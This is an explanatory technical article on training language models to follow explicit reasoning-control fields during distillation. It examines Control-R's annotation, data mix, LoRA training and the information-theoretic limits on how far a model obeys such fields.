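# Conditioning a language model's reasoning on explicit control fields during distillation, and whether the model obeys them

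## What does it mean to condition reasoning on control fields?

A control field is a named rating of how a language model reasons through a problem, such as "search_depth: 8" or "efficiency: 7", which the model receives as part of its input. Developers train a model on worked solutions labeled with these ratings. A user can then set different values for a new question, hoping the model's reasoning will change to match. The technique grew out of earlier work on steering the style and quality of generated text, and *Control-R* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning.

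### One question, two traces

Two solvers are asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and both correctly answer 2,500. The first notes that there are 50 such numbers and recalls that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The second pairs 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, sees that each pair makes 100, but counts 24 pairs and gets 2,400. Suspecting a mistake, this solver tries the method on the odd numbers from 1 to 7, finds that it works, then recounts the pairs and gets 2,500 from 25 pairs.

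A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The same model can produce traces of very different lengths. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses to each question from several models. On competition mathematics questions, the shortest of R1-32B's 20 traces averaged 5,791 tokens and the longest averaged 19,233. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The shortest traces led to the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 38% for the longest.

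A language model writes by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the i-th. Training adjusts the model so that the texts in its training set become more probable. The number that training pushes down, the loss, adds up −log p over the tokens. It is small where the model had given the actual next token a high probability and large where it had not.

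Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a model already trained on a large body of text, using pairs of a question and a desired response. The question serves only as input. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), for example, the loss covers only the tokens of the trace and the answer. If a stronger model wrote the responses, the procedure is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the model being trained the student.

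*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) traces distillation to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and the use of teacher-written text as the training target to Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush in 2016. In the 2015 version, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Reasoning distillation mostly relies on sampled text instead, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two practical reasons: companies often do not reveal their models' probabilities, and models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities do not line up.

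Usually, the teacher generates a trace and an answer for each question, and developers discard the examples with wrong answers. They don't filter on the reasoning, so both solutions to the odd-number question would be kept. The teacher's reasoning habits also remain in the training data, and *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students can pick up long and unnecessary reasoning this way.

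Now suppose a student trains on both odd-number traces with no label on either, so the same input has two different targets. The student minimizes its loss by giving each trace a probability of one half. An ideal student would therefore write the short trace half the time and the long one the other half, and the user couldn't choose which. Zhang and colleagues warn that a student trained this way may end up "arbitrarily averaging multiple reasoning styles", though "averaging" is a little misleading, since an ideal student wouldn't write a trace of medium length.

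Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula for this situation. Their example is a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit without being told which is which. Applied to the two traces, with w for the next token and h for the text so far, it comes to:

$$P(w \mid h)=P(\text{short} \mid h)\,P(w \mid \text{short}, h)+P(\text{long} \mid h)\,P(w \mid \text{long}, h)$$

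P(short | h) and P(long | h) estimate how likely each style is, given the text so far. At the start of the odd-number question, both are 0.5. Once the student has written "Pair 1 with 99", P(long | h) is close to 1. Similarly, a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the model in Castillo and colleagues' example into Reddit style.

A control string is text that lists all the fields. Developers append it to the question so that the student doesn't have to guess which trace to produce. The first training example now reads "What is the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99? length: 2; checking: 1", and the second has the same question followed by "length: 8; checking: 9". Because the two inputs differ, the student can give nearly all the probability to the right trace for each one. A student that uses the string therefore reaches a lower loss than one that ignores it.

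A simpler way to get short or long reasoning is to train a separate student for each. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning with OmniThought*. They assembled about two million traces for 708,000 problems and rated the correct ones from 0 to 9 for verbosity. They then picked 10,000 problems that each had a terse, a middling and a wordy trace, and trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on each set. Each copy took on the verbosity of its training data. They used the ratings to sort the data and never gave them to the students as input. A control string, by contrast, is supposed to let one student reason at all three levels of verbosity.

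The best reasoning length seems to depend on the problem. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the three students did about equally well on easy school mathematics. The student with medium-length reasoning did best on a harder set, and the one with the longest reasoning did best on problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Hassid and colleagues also fine-tuned models on short and long traces, and found that the long traces lengthened the reasoning without a significant gain in accuracy. The two results partly conflict, but either one gives users a reason to want control over reasoning length.

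### A label is not an instruction

A control field in the training data, such as "length: 2", is a measurement of a finished reasoning trace. An annotator, which may be a model or a person, reads the trace and rates it, and developers then put the rating in front of the trace. For example, "search_depth: 8" precedes a trace that the annotator judged to be deep. Each trace therefore matches its field unless the annotator made a mistake. An instruction such as "think briefly" looks similar, but somebody writes it before the trace exists, so the trace may not comply.

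A control field worded as an instruction can be a label computed from what the model has already written. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), a model receives the prompt "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If its answer is wrong, a script changes the prompt to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model is trained on the new prompt paired with the original answer.

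When a user sets a control field, no trace exists yet for its value to describe, so the value has to work as a request. The student has learned from training only which traces tend to follow which strings. That may be enough for an ordinary request, such as a long trace for a hard problem. But a short trace for a hard problem is a counterfactual request, meaning one for a value that would not normally go with the question, and the training data may contain few or no examples of it.

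Some fields also work better as descriptions than as requests. An annotator can score a finished trace 9 out of 9 for correctness, but a user who writes "correctness: 9" in a prompt hasn't told the model how to achieve it.

### From control codes to reasoning traces

The idea of putting a label in front of text is older than reasoning models. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code at the head of each passage. In place of p(x) the model learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code c:

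$$p(x \mid c)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The codes came from where the text was found, so nobody had to judge the passages. An encyclopedia article got the code "Wikipedia", and a product review carried its star rating. Given the code "Reviews" and the opening "A knife", the model continued "is a tool and this one does the job well". The same opening led to a scream and a spider under the code "Horror". Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up the address of a news story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year in it. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

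*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used computed labels instead of labels that came with the text. A scoring function rated each sentence or line of the training documents. Those that scored at or above a threshold got a "good" marker in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" marker. The trained model then generated text conditioned on the "good" marker.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a four-step method from NVIDIA, replaced the single mark with several graded attributes and applied them to a chatbot's responses.

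1. They trained an attribute prediction model, which reads a prompt and a response and writes out ratings from 0 to 9, in a form like "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". It learned from 48,800 conversations in Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people had rated the responses.
2. They ran this model over their training conversations, including some 349,000 from another dataset that had no such ratings. Machine ratings also evened out differences between strict and lenient human raters.
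3. They fine-tuned a language model to write each response y given the prompt x and the ratings v, with the loss $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$.
4. They asked the resulting model for many responses at quality 9, had the attribute prediction model rate what came out, and fine-tuned again on the responses with these new ratings.

In the training template for the attribute prediction model, the ratings come after the response, and the loss is computed on the ratings. For the language model, Dong and colleagues put the ratings before the response and computed the loss on the response, which turned the ratings from a label into an input. The method's last step added only about half a percentage point to their main score, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) left it out when they repeated the method with a new dataset in *HelpSteer*.

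*Control-R* applied SteerLM's labelling and third step to reasoning traces instead of chatbot responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated finished traces on eleven attributes, and the ratings were added after the question as a control string. Zhang and colleagues call their training method conditional distillation fine-tuning, and its loss has the same form as SteerLM's.

All of these methods except CTRL's require someone to choose and score a set of attributes, and all of them put the label in the same text stream as everything else. Castillo and colleagues instead use an automatic tool to extract features from the upcoming text, and supply them to the model through a separate component that the text stream can read from but not write to. They worry that a model can mistake controls for data, or data for controls, when both arrive through one channel, as they do with a control string at the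 end of a question.

### Good answers and changed reasoning

A user who fills in a control string wants good answers and reasoning that changes as requested. Obedience is how closely the reasoning trace's values, measured after generation, match the ones the user requested. A model trained with labels can give good answers without much obedience, and the SteerLM experiments show how.

Dong and colleagues trained a baseline on the Open Assistant conversations without ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 79.7% of what ChatGPT 3.5 scored. Adding the human ratings to the same data raised this to 96.2%. Part of the gain may come from length, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and SteerLM's were long, but human judges also preferred the finished model to two rivals. Wang and colleagues found a similar jump. Their model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation,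 while a model trained on Open Assistant without ratings scored 6.29.

The likely reason is that the ratings separate good examples from bad. Open Assistant contains many poor responses, and a model trained without ratings imitates those too. With ratings, the model can learn what a response of quality 9 looks like. The user always requests 9, so the model's behavior at quality 4 doesn't matter. The score might barely drop even if the model ignored every other attribute in the string.

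The other control fields had mixed effects. Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations whose opening prompts were likely to draw inappropriate replies and raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 9. An automatic classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1, and their average toxicity was 0.063 at the lowest setting and 0.104 at the highest. The average rose at each step across the four settings tested, but the total increase was small. Changing the humour setting had a more abrupt effect. At 9 the model told a joke on request, and at 6 or below it replied "I don't know any jokes".

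In Wang and colleagues' model, raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising complexity lifted the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. Reading level is a crude measure of intellectual depth, so it may have missed some of the change. Still, the model followed the verbosity field closely and the complexity field weakly, if at all, and its MT-Bench score does not show this difference. The training does not force a closer match, because the original SteerLM method "does not explicitly enforce" the attributes it conditions on (*HelpSteer2*, 2024).

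In *Control-R*, accuracy on a standard mathematics test barely changed whether the user set every field to 0, 5 or 9. This doesn't show whether the model obeyed the fields, because it could have followed them and still found the right answers, or ignored them entirely. To find out, somebody has to rate the traces again and compare the ratings with the requested values.

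## How are the fields, the data and the model made?

Zhang and colleagues designed their control fields to address underthinking and overthinking, two common faults in reasoning traces. A model underthinks when it rushes to an answer without trying other approaches or questioning its own work. It overthinks when it repeats arguments and explores every possibility. To correct either fault, a user needs fields that describe how a trace explores a problem, as well as fields that describe the quality of the result.

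### A trace as a search tree

The fields come from treating a reasoning trace as a search through a tree. For a question q, the model writes a trace R = (r₁, …, rₙ), and each step rᵢ corresponds to one node of a tree τ(q). The model goes one node deeper when it continues a line of thought, starts a new branch when it tries another approach, and backtracks when it returns to an earlier step after noticing a mistake.

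The longer of the two odd-number solutions forms a small tree. The solver pairs up the numbers, counts 24 pairs and reaches 2,400, which is a dead end. In a side branch, the solver tests the method on the numbers from 1 to 7, then goes back to the count, finds 25 pairs and gets 2,500. The shorter solution is a single path.

The tree was used only to choose which attributes to define in Control-R. A language model then rated each trace on those attributes by reading it, and no step split the trace into nodes or counted its branches. Counting would have given "search depth" an exact meaning, such as the number of steps on the longest path. A rating can reflect whether the steps were worth taking, but two raters may disagree, and measuring obedience later also requires a rater.

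### The eleven fields

Five fields describe how the model carries out the search, and six describe the quality of the result. Each field takes a whole number from 0 to 9. The last column of the table shows the scores from a sample annotation published by Zhang and colleagues.

| Field | A trace scoring 0 | A trace scoring 9 | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Execution** | | | |
| search_depth | stops after a step or two | reasons in many layers, for example by splitting the problem into parts | 8 |
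| search_breadth | follows one path | compares several approaches or cases | 7 |
| error_detection | hardly checks, or flags correct work as wrong | checks often and accurately | 8 |
| error_correction | leaves mistakes in place, or spoils correct work | backtracks and retries until the work is right | 7 |
| strategy_switching | changes method blindly, or clings to one | changes method for a good reason | 6 |
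| **Quality** | | | |
| correctness | ends in a wrong answer | ends in the standard answer | 9 |
| efficiency | makes many useless attempts | gets a good result in few steps | 7 |
| completeness | omits conditions, cases or key steps | covers everything the task needs | 8 |
| coherence | contradicts itself | hangs together throughout | 8 |
| knowledge_accuracy | gets many facts or concepts wrong | gets them all right | 9 |
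| clarity_of_steps | is confusing and skips steps | is easy to follow | 8 |

Some of these scales measure two things at once. A high error_detection score requires checks that are both frequent and accurate, so a trace in which the model constantly doubts correct steps could score low. The bottom of the strategy_switching scale covers two opposite behaviors, jumping between methods at random and sticking rigidly to one. A user who writes "strategy_switching: 0" might get either, and there is no obvious number for making the model stick sensibly to one method.

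The error_correction scale also has no clear score for a trace without mistakes, such as the shorter odd-number solution. An annotator could reasonably give it 0 because no correcting took place, or 9 because no error remains. If the annotator scores such traces inconsistently, the same number will be attached to quite different traces in the student's training data.

"Correctness" and "knowledge_accuracy" describe outcomes that a model can't simply choose. At best, a student might learn that traces with high correctness scores tend to include checks of earlier steps, and respond to "correctness: 9" by checking more. The field would then be an indirect way to request error detection.

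The eleven fields do not include length, the one attribute that a program could measure exactly. A user who wants a short trace has to ask for it indirectly, perhaps through low depth or high efficiency.

### From a trace to a control string

GPT-4o scored every trace. Its prompt defined 0 and 9 on each scale, much as in the table, but not the values in between, so the difference between a 4 and a 6 depended on GPT-4o's interpretation. The prompt required all eleven scores in a fixed format, followed by a justification of one to five short sentences.

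Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for this step. Temperature controls how randomly each token is picked, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable one, so the same trace should get the same scores each time. The scores could still be inaccurate, because if GPT-4o consistently mistakes long traces for deep ones, it will do so at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between its scores and those of human raters, whereas SteerLM's attribute model learned from human ratings.

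Two details of the prompt make errors more likely. The correctness scale refers to the standard answer, but the prompt has no separate place for that answer, so GPT-4o may have had to judge correctness from the trace alone. GPT-4o also wrote its justification after the eleven scores, so the justification could not inform them.

A script then turned the scores into a single line. For the sample annotation, it begins "search_depth: 8; search_breadth: 7; error_detection: 8" and continues with the other eight fields in the order of the table. Tags enclose the string, which goes on a new line after the question. The string omits the justification, so the student receives only the numbers.

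Because GPT-4o scores all eleven attributes in one pass, its scores for depth, correctness and the other attributes are already in its input when it scores coherence, and they can influence that score. A trace that gets high scores early may keep getting 8s and 9s. Some correlation would be genuine, because a trace full of factual errors is unlikely to reach the right answer. But correlation of either kind makes it harder for the student to learn what each field does. If depth and completeness nearly always rise together in the training data, the student can't learn which of the two goes with longer chains of reasoning. Scoring each attribute in a separate pass would have kept one score from influencing the next, but it would have required eleven times as many calls to GPT-4o.

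### Where the traces came from

The dataset, Control-R-4K, has three subsets.

| Subset | Traces | Problems | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2,610 | AIME exams from 1983 to 2023, AMC exams from 2022, and a random sample from MATH, a set of competition problems | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Search task | 1,895 | the 24-point game and calculus | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Extended | 35,000 | three existing datasets of mathematics, code and science | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking |

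The "4K" in the name fits only the main and search subsets, which together hold 4,505 traces. The extended subset brings the total to 39,505, 89% of which comes from datasets that other groups had already published.

A program generated the search problems from random rules. In the 24-point game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The right first step is rarely obvious, so a solver tries many combinations and abandons most of them, which makes the game a good source of traces with many branches. The calculus problems cover derivatives, integrals, limits and differential equations.

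For these two subsets, Zhang and colleagues sampled traces from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They raised the temperature to 1.0 to get more varied responses. A grading tool compared each final answer with the reference answer, and they discarded traces with wrong answers.

The extended subset consists of existing traces, used unchanged. About 17,000 came from *Sky-T1*, a project by the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley. NovaSky collected traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to rewrite them in a tidier format. Roughly another 17,000 came from Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos*, which followed the same method but used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and left its traces unedited. The last 1,000 came from *s1* (2025), which paired carefully selected questions with traces from Google's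 Gemini Thinking Experimental.

Mixing sources gives the student more variety, but it also ties the field values to things other than reasoning style. The clarity score of a Sky-T1 trace partly reflects GPT-4o-mini's rewriting. If GPT-4o scored the rewritten traces higher for clarity than DeepSeek-R1's, the student would also learn to associate high clarity values with Sky-T1's format. Subject matter could have a similar effect. Around 10,000 of the traces solve programming problems, and NovaSky suggest that reasoning about code involves extra steps, such as simulating test inputs, while mathematical reasoning is more direct. Error-detection scores may therefore differ as much between code and mathematics as between careful and careless traces.

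The overlap between the two large datasets is probably helpful. Bespoke Labs reused NovaSky's recipe, so many questions likely appear in both, once with a trace from QwQ and once with a trace from DeepSeek-R1. For these questions, the student sees two control strings and two different traces, which is the situation Zhang and colleagues designed their training method for. They don't report how many questions have more than one trace.

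### Which values did the student see?

Discarding traces with wrong answers keeps the student from imitating failed solutions, but it also removes most of the traces that deserve a low correctness score. Zhang and colleagues discarded such traces from the main and search subsets, and the two large datasets already excluded them. NovaSky describes its mathematics and coding data as verified correct responses. It matched mathematical answers against reference solutions and ran tests on the code.

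Bespoke Labs found that NovaSky's method for extracting mathematical answers often failed and threw out correct solutions. They checked solutions with GPT-4o-mini instead, which raised the share of correct solutions they kept from 25% to 73%. Either method would have left few wrong answers in the data. The 1,000 traces from *s1* are only 2.5% of the total, so they could not add many low scores even if many of them were wrong.

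Low correctness scores may still occur in the filtered subsets, but many would be mistakes by GPT-4o in scoring traces that had reached the right answer. A student trained on those examples would associate "correctness: 2" with correct solutions that GPT-4o had scored as wrong. A user who later writes "correctness: 2" is asking for an incorrect solution, and the training data contain very few of those.

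The other fields could have a similar problem. Strong teachers wrote all of the traces, so incoherent reasoning and factual errors were probably uncommon. The sample annotation has no score below 6, although that is only one example. Zhang and colleagues report no averages, ranges or histograms for any field, so we can't tell whether the student was trained on a thousand traces with a search depth of 2 or none.

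A public copy of the annotated data would show how the scores are distributed. In early 2025, Di Zhang's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed two likely candidates. One, named "R1-distillations-with-annotations", had 34,100 rows, close to the size of the extended subset. The other had "17k" added to the name and 16,700 rows, about as many as Bespoke-Stratos. The names suggest that both datasets include GPT-4o's eleven scores, but neither listing describes the annotations, so this would have to be confirmed before using them to find the distribution. Neither row count matches 4,505 or 39,505, and the Hugging Face page for Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't link to a dataset.

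Single-field counts would help but wouldn't be enough, because the student has to respond to whole strings. Eleven fields with ten values each allow 100 billion strings, and the training data contain at most 39,505 of them. For nearly every string a user might write, the student must generalize from similar strings. How well it can do this depends on whether the fields varied independently, so the problem of correlated scores applies here too.

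### Training the student

The student started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. It had been trained to follow instructions, but not on long reasoning traces of this kind. NovaSky and Bespoke Labs fine-tuned the same model on their own datasets without control strings, so their models are useful comparisons, although the training settings and the rest of the data also differ.

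Zhang and colleagues did not adjust all 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. (The usual formula also includes a constant scaling factor.) The number r is the rank, and a smaller r means fewer numbers to train. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust 25 million numbers. At rank 16, which Zhang and colleagues chose, B and A together have 160,000, or 0.64% as many. They added these corrections to all the linear layers, the parts of the model that multiply by a weight matrix.

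LoRA saves a great deal of memory, but it limits how much each matrix can change. Rank 16 may be enough for the model to learn to respond to a short string of numbers, or it may be enough for the general habit of long reasoning but not for eleven separate adjustments. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version with a higher rank or with full fine-tuning, so their results don't show which is true.

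Each training step used a batch of 32 traces, one for each of the 32 processors. The learning rate, which sets how large a change each step makes, rose to 0.00005 over the first tenth of training and then fell along a smooth curve. Training ran for 1,660 steps, which comes to

$$\frac{1{,}660 \times 32}{39{,}505} \approx 1.3$$

passes through the data. The student therefore saw most traces only once. (If training had used just the 4,505 traces that the name suggests, the same number of steps would have made almost 12 passes.) A single pass limits how much the student can memorize, but it also gives rare field values very little influence. If a value appeared in ten traces, the student would have had about thirteen chances to learn from it.

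The loss at the end of training was 0.4431. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the student gave the teacher's actual next token a probability of about 64% (a geometric mean). This loss doesn't show whether the control string helped, because tokens are predictable mostly from the question and the trace so far, and a student that ignored the string could also reach a low loss. Testing this would require a second student trained on the same traces without strings, and Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

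The paper also describes no training examples without a control string, so the finished model, Control-R-32B, was not trained to answer questions without one.

### The prompt at test time

At test time, Zhang and colleagues set all eleven fields to 9 for every question. The prompt contains the question, the control string, and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. They use no system prompt, the separate message that developers often use to set a model's general behavior.

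A high score in one field can make a high score in another harder to reach. According to the annotation prompt, a trace earns a 9 for search breadth by comparing several possibilities or repeatedly trying different paths, and a 9 for error correction by backtracking and retrying several times. A 9 for efficiency requires a good result in as few steps as possible. A trace could in principle earn all three, for instance on a problem where every approach is necessary. Such traces were probably scarce in the training data, so the student may have seldom or never seen the string of all 9s that Zhang and colleagues used for their main results. They acknowledge that finding the best values for a task may take manual tuning.

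Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sometimes skip the reasoning and go straight to an answer. To prevent this, the program follows DeepSeek's advice and ends the prompt with the marker that opens the thinking block, and the model continues from there. This gives every question a chance at a full trace, but the control string can no longer determine whether the model starts thinking. Even when a user sets search_depth to 0 on an easy question, the model begins inside a thinking block, and the prompt tells it to go step by step.

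## What does the conditional likelihood objective teach?

Zhang and colleagues rely on the loss alone to teach their student to use the control string. The training data determine how much the student can lower its loss by using the string, and no part of the training checks whether the student's own traces match the string's values.

### The formulas

As with any text, the probability of a trace R is the product of its token probabilities. Without a control string, the student predicts each token $r_t$ from the question q and the earlier tokens, so each factor is $P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, q)$ and the product over all T tokens is $P(R \mid q)$. The control string C becomes one more input to every prediction:

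$$P(R \mid q, C)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, q, C)$$

Conditional distillation fine-tuning minimizes the loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q,C,R}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(r_i \mid q,C,r_{<i})$$

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, n is the number of pieces in the trace, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples, each made up of a question, a control string and a trace. Zhang and colleagues use $r_i$ for a whole reasoning step in the loss and for a single token in the product above. The total is the same either way, because a step's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

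Suppose the student reads the odd-number question followed by "length: 2; checking: 1" and assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the first three tokens of the short trace. Those tokens add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 to the loss. The loss measures how well the student predicts the teacher's tokens. It does not score any text the student writes, so training rewards obedience only indirectly, through better predictions of the teacher's text.

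### Would a student without fields blend styles?

Zhang and colleagues warn that training without C can cause two different problems, inconsistency and averaging. An inconsistent student writes a short trace on one run and a long one on the next, while a student that averages writes a trace of intermediate length that no teacher wrote.

The loss itself leads only to inconsistency. Let p be the true frequencies in the training data. Without C, the expected loss is

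$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(R \mid q)\right]=H(R \mid q)+\mathbb{E}_q\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(R \mid q)\,\|\,P_\theta(R \mid q)\big)$$

H(R | q) is the entropy of the traces, which measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the question. Training the student can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best possible student therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data:

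$$P_\theta(R \mid q)=p(R \mid q)=\sum_C p(C \mid q)\,p(R \mid q,C)$$

Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a control string at random, with probability equal to its frequency with that question, and then generating a trace that fits it. Each of the student's traces therefore mostly keeps to one style.

The idea that a model averages conflicting examples probably comes from models that predict a number. The reward models in *HelpSteer2*, for instance, learned to predict ratings by minimizing squared error. If such a model saw the same response twice, rated 2 once and 4 once, its best prediction would be 3. A language model instead has to write one word or another, such as "There" or "Pair" at the start of the odd-number solution, because no word lies halfway between them.

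Real students fall short of this ideal, so averaging is still possible. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that sufficient student capacity and exact optimization rarely hold in language model distillation. The divergence in the formula above also heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher writes. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a student with limited capacity may spread its probability too widely as a result.

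*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that once training has converged, the student's entropy, averaged over the training text, equals its loss. The loss is the teacher's entropy plus the divergence between teacher and student, so a student that can't match its teacher ends up more uncertain than the teacher by exactly that divergence. In tests on OLMo 2, a family of openly available models of several sizes, the result held closely after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, on the data each model had last trained on.

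A poorly fitted student therefore gives some probability to text that its teacher would never produce. For example, it might begin the terse odd-number solution and then start rechecking a count it hasn't made. Zhang and colleagues' worry about averaging thus applies to a weak student, and a control string only partly addresses it. The string specifies the style, but a student that fits the traces badly will still spread its probability too widely within each style. We can't tell how serious this is from Control-R's final loss of 0.4431, because the loss combines the teachers' real variety with the student's errors.

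### How much does the string lower the loss?

With the string in the input, the lowest reachable loss falls from H(R | q) to H(R | q, C). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(R;C \mid q)=H(R \mid q)-H(R \mid q,C)$$

In the odd-number example, the choice between two equally likely traces has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. The control string removes all of this uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information about the trace.

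Castillo and colleagues derive this gap in an appendix on conditional pretraining. Their control signal describes the next segment of a document, and the text so far takes the place of the question, but the algebra is the same. They also prove that a model whose predictions ignore the signal can't have an expected loss below the higher of the two floors, so a student whose expected loss is below H(R | q) must be using the string.

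The same quantity can be written the other way round:

$$I(R;C \mid q)=H(C \mid q)-H(C \mid R,q)$$

In this version, the string can't add more information than H(C | q), the uncertainty about the string that remains once the question is known. Suppose GPT-4o gave every 24-point game a 9 for search breadth and every simple derivative a 1. The student could then work out the breadth from the question, and the field would add no information. A user who later asked for a narrow search on a 24-point game would be relying on a field that the student never needed to use in training. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant et al., 2022) describes this as the attribute failing to be independent of the input.

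The surest way to keep a student from ignoring the control field is to train it on several traces with different ratings for the same question, because it then can't infer the ratings from the question. If a question has only one trace, the student could memorize the pair and never need the field. Control-R's short training run left little opportunity for memorization, but the student could still have learned broader patterns, such as which kinds of problem get high breadth scores.

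*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) tests how labels affect models trained on artificial text. The sentences came from 32 grammars, each made by choosing one of two rule sets at each of five levels. Labels in front of a sentence identified some or all of its rule sets, but blank tokens replaced the labels in half of the training examples. At test time, the models had a much lower loss when they received labels. Without labels, they did no better than a model trained without any.

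Conditioning on the control fields can lower the loss in Control-R only slightly. Eleven fields with ten values each carry at most 36.5 bits, and only if every combination is equally likely for every question. If the scores were all 7, 8 or 9, the maximum would be 17.4 bits. Training code usually measures loss in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. Over a trace of 10,000 tokens, 36.5 bits come to 0.0025 nats per token, or about half a percent of Control-R's final loss. The training curve would therefore look almost the same with or without the control string, even if the model used all the information in it.

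The saving also exists only during training, when the string comes from an annotator who has read the finished trace. A user writes the string without having seen the trace. Castillo and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, which gains no information from its control signal at test time because it predicts that signal from the text so far. After training, the model's predictions still depend on the signal, and this dependence lets a user steer the model.

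### An annotator who is right 90% of the time

So far the labels have been accurate. Now suppose an annotator labels each trace correctly 90% of the time and makes mistakes at random. If 70% of the teacher's traces for some question are long and 30% are short, the traces divide as follows.

| | Label "long" | Label "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long trace** | 63% | 7% | 70% |
| **Short trace** | 3% | 27% | 30% |
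| **Total** | 66% | 34% | 100% |

To find what the field is worth, let h(x) be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x:

$$h(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

Before seeing the trace, someone would expect the label "short" 34% of the time. After seeing it, the only uncertainty is whether the annotator made a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. The difference is

$$I(R;C \mid q)=h(0.34)-h(0.10)=0.925-0.469\approx 0.46 \text{ bits}$$

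for the whole trace. Perfect labels would have been worth h(0.30), or 0.88 bits, so an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the field's value.

Now a user asks for "short". A perfectly fitted student reproduces what followed that label in the training data:

$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{"short"})=\frac{0.07}{0.07+0.27}\approx 0.21$$

The student writes a long trace about 21% of the time, and further training on the same data won't help, because that rate minimizes the training loss. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same effect in image generators. When labels are noisy, the images under each label are a mixture of images with different true labels, and a model trained on them generates from that mixture.

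A request for "long" fails much less often, 4.5% of the time. Long traces are more common, so even a low error rate puts many of them under the wrong label. The problem gets worse as the requested style becomes rarer.

| Share of traces that are short | Value of the field | Long traces when the user asks for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| 30% | 0.46 bits | 21% |
| 5% | 0.12 bits | 68% |
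| 1% | 0.02 bits | 92% |

The last two rows represent counterfactual requests, such as a short trace for a hard problem. The annotator is just as accurate as before, but most traces labeled "short" are now mislabeled long ones. Using the field therefore barely improves the student's likelihood, and even a student that uses it perfectly still usually writes a long trace when the label is "short".

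These figures assume random mistakes. GPT-4o rated Control-R's traces at temperature 0, so its mistakes probably depended on the traces. If the trace determined the label, the field in the 70/30 example would lower the loss by the full h(0.34), or 0.92 bits, twice as much as before. A request for "short" would still produce a long trace 21% of the time. The extra reduction would come from learning which long traces GPT-4o tends to label short, perhaps those with few line breaks. A field can therefore lower the loss considerably without making the student obey it more often.

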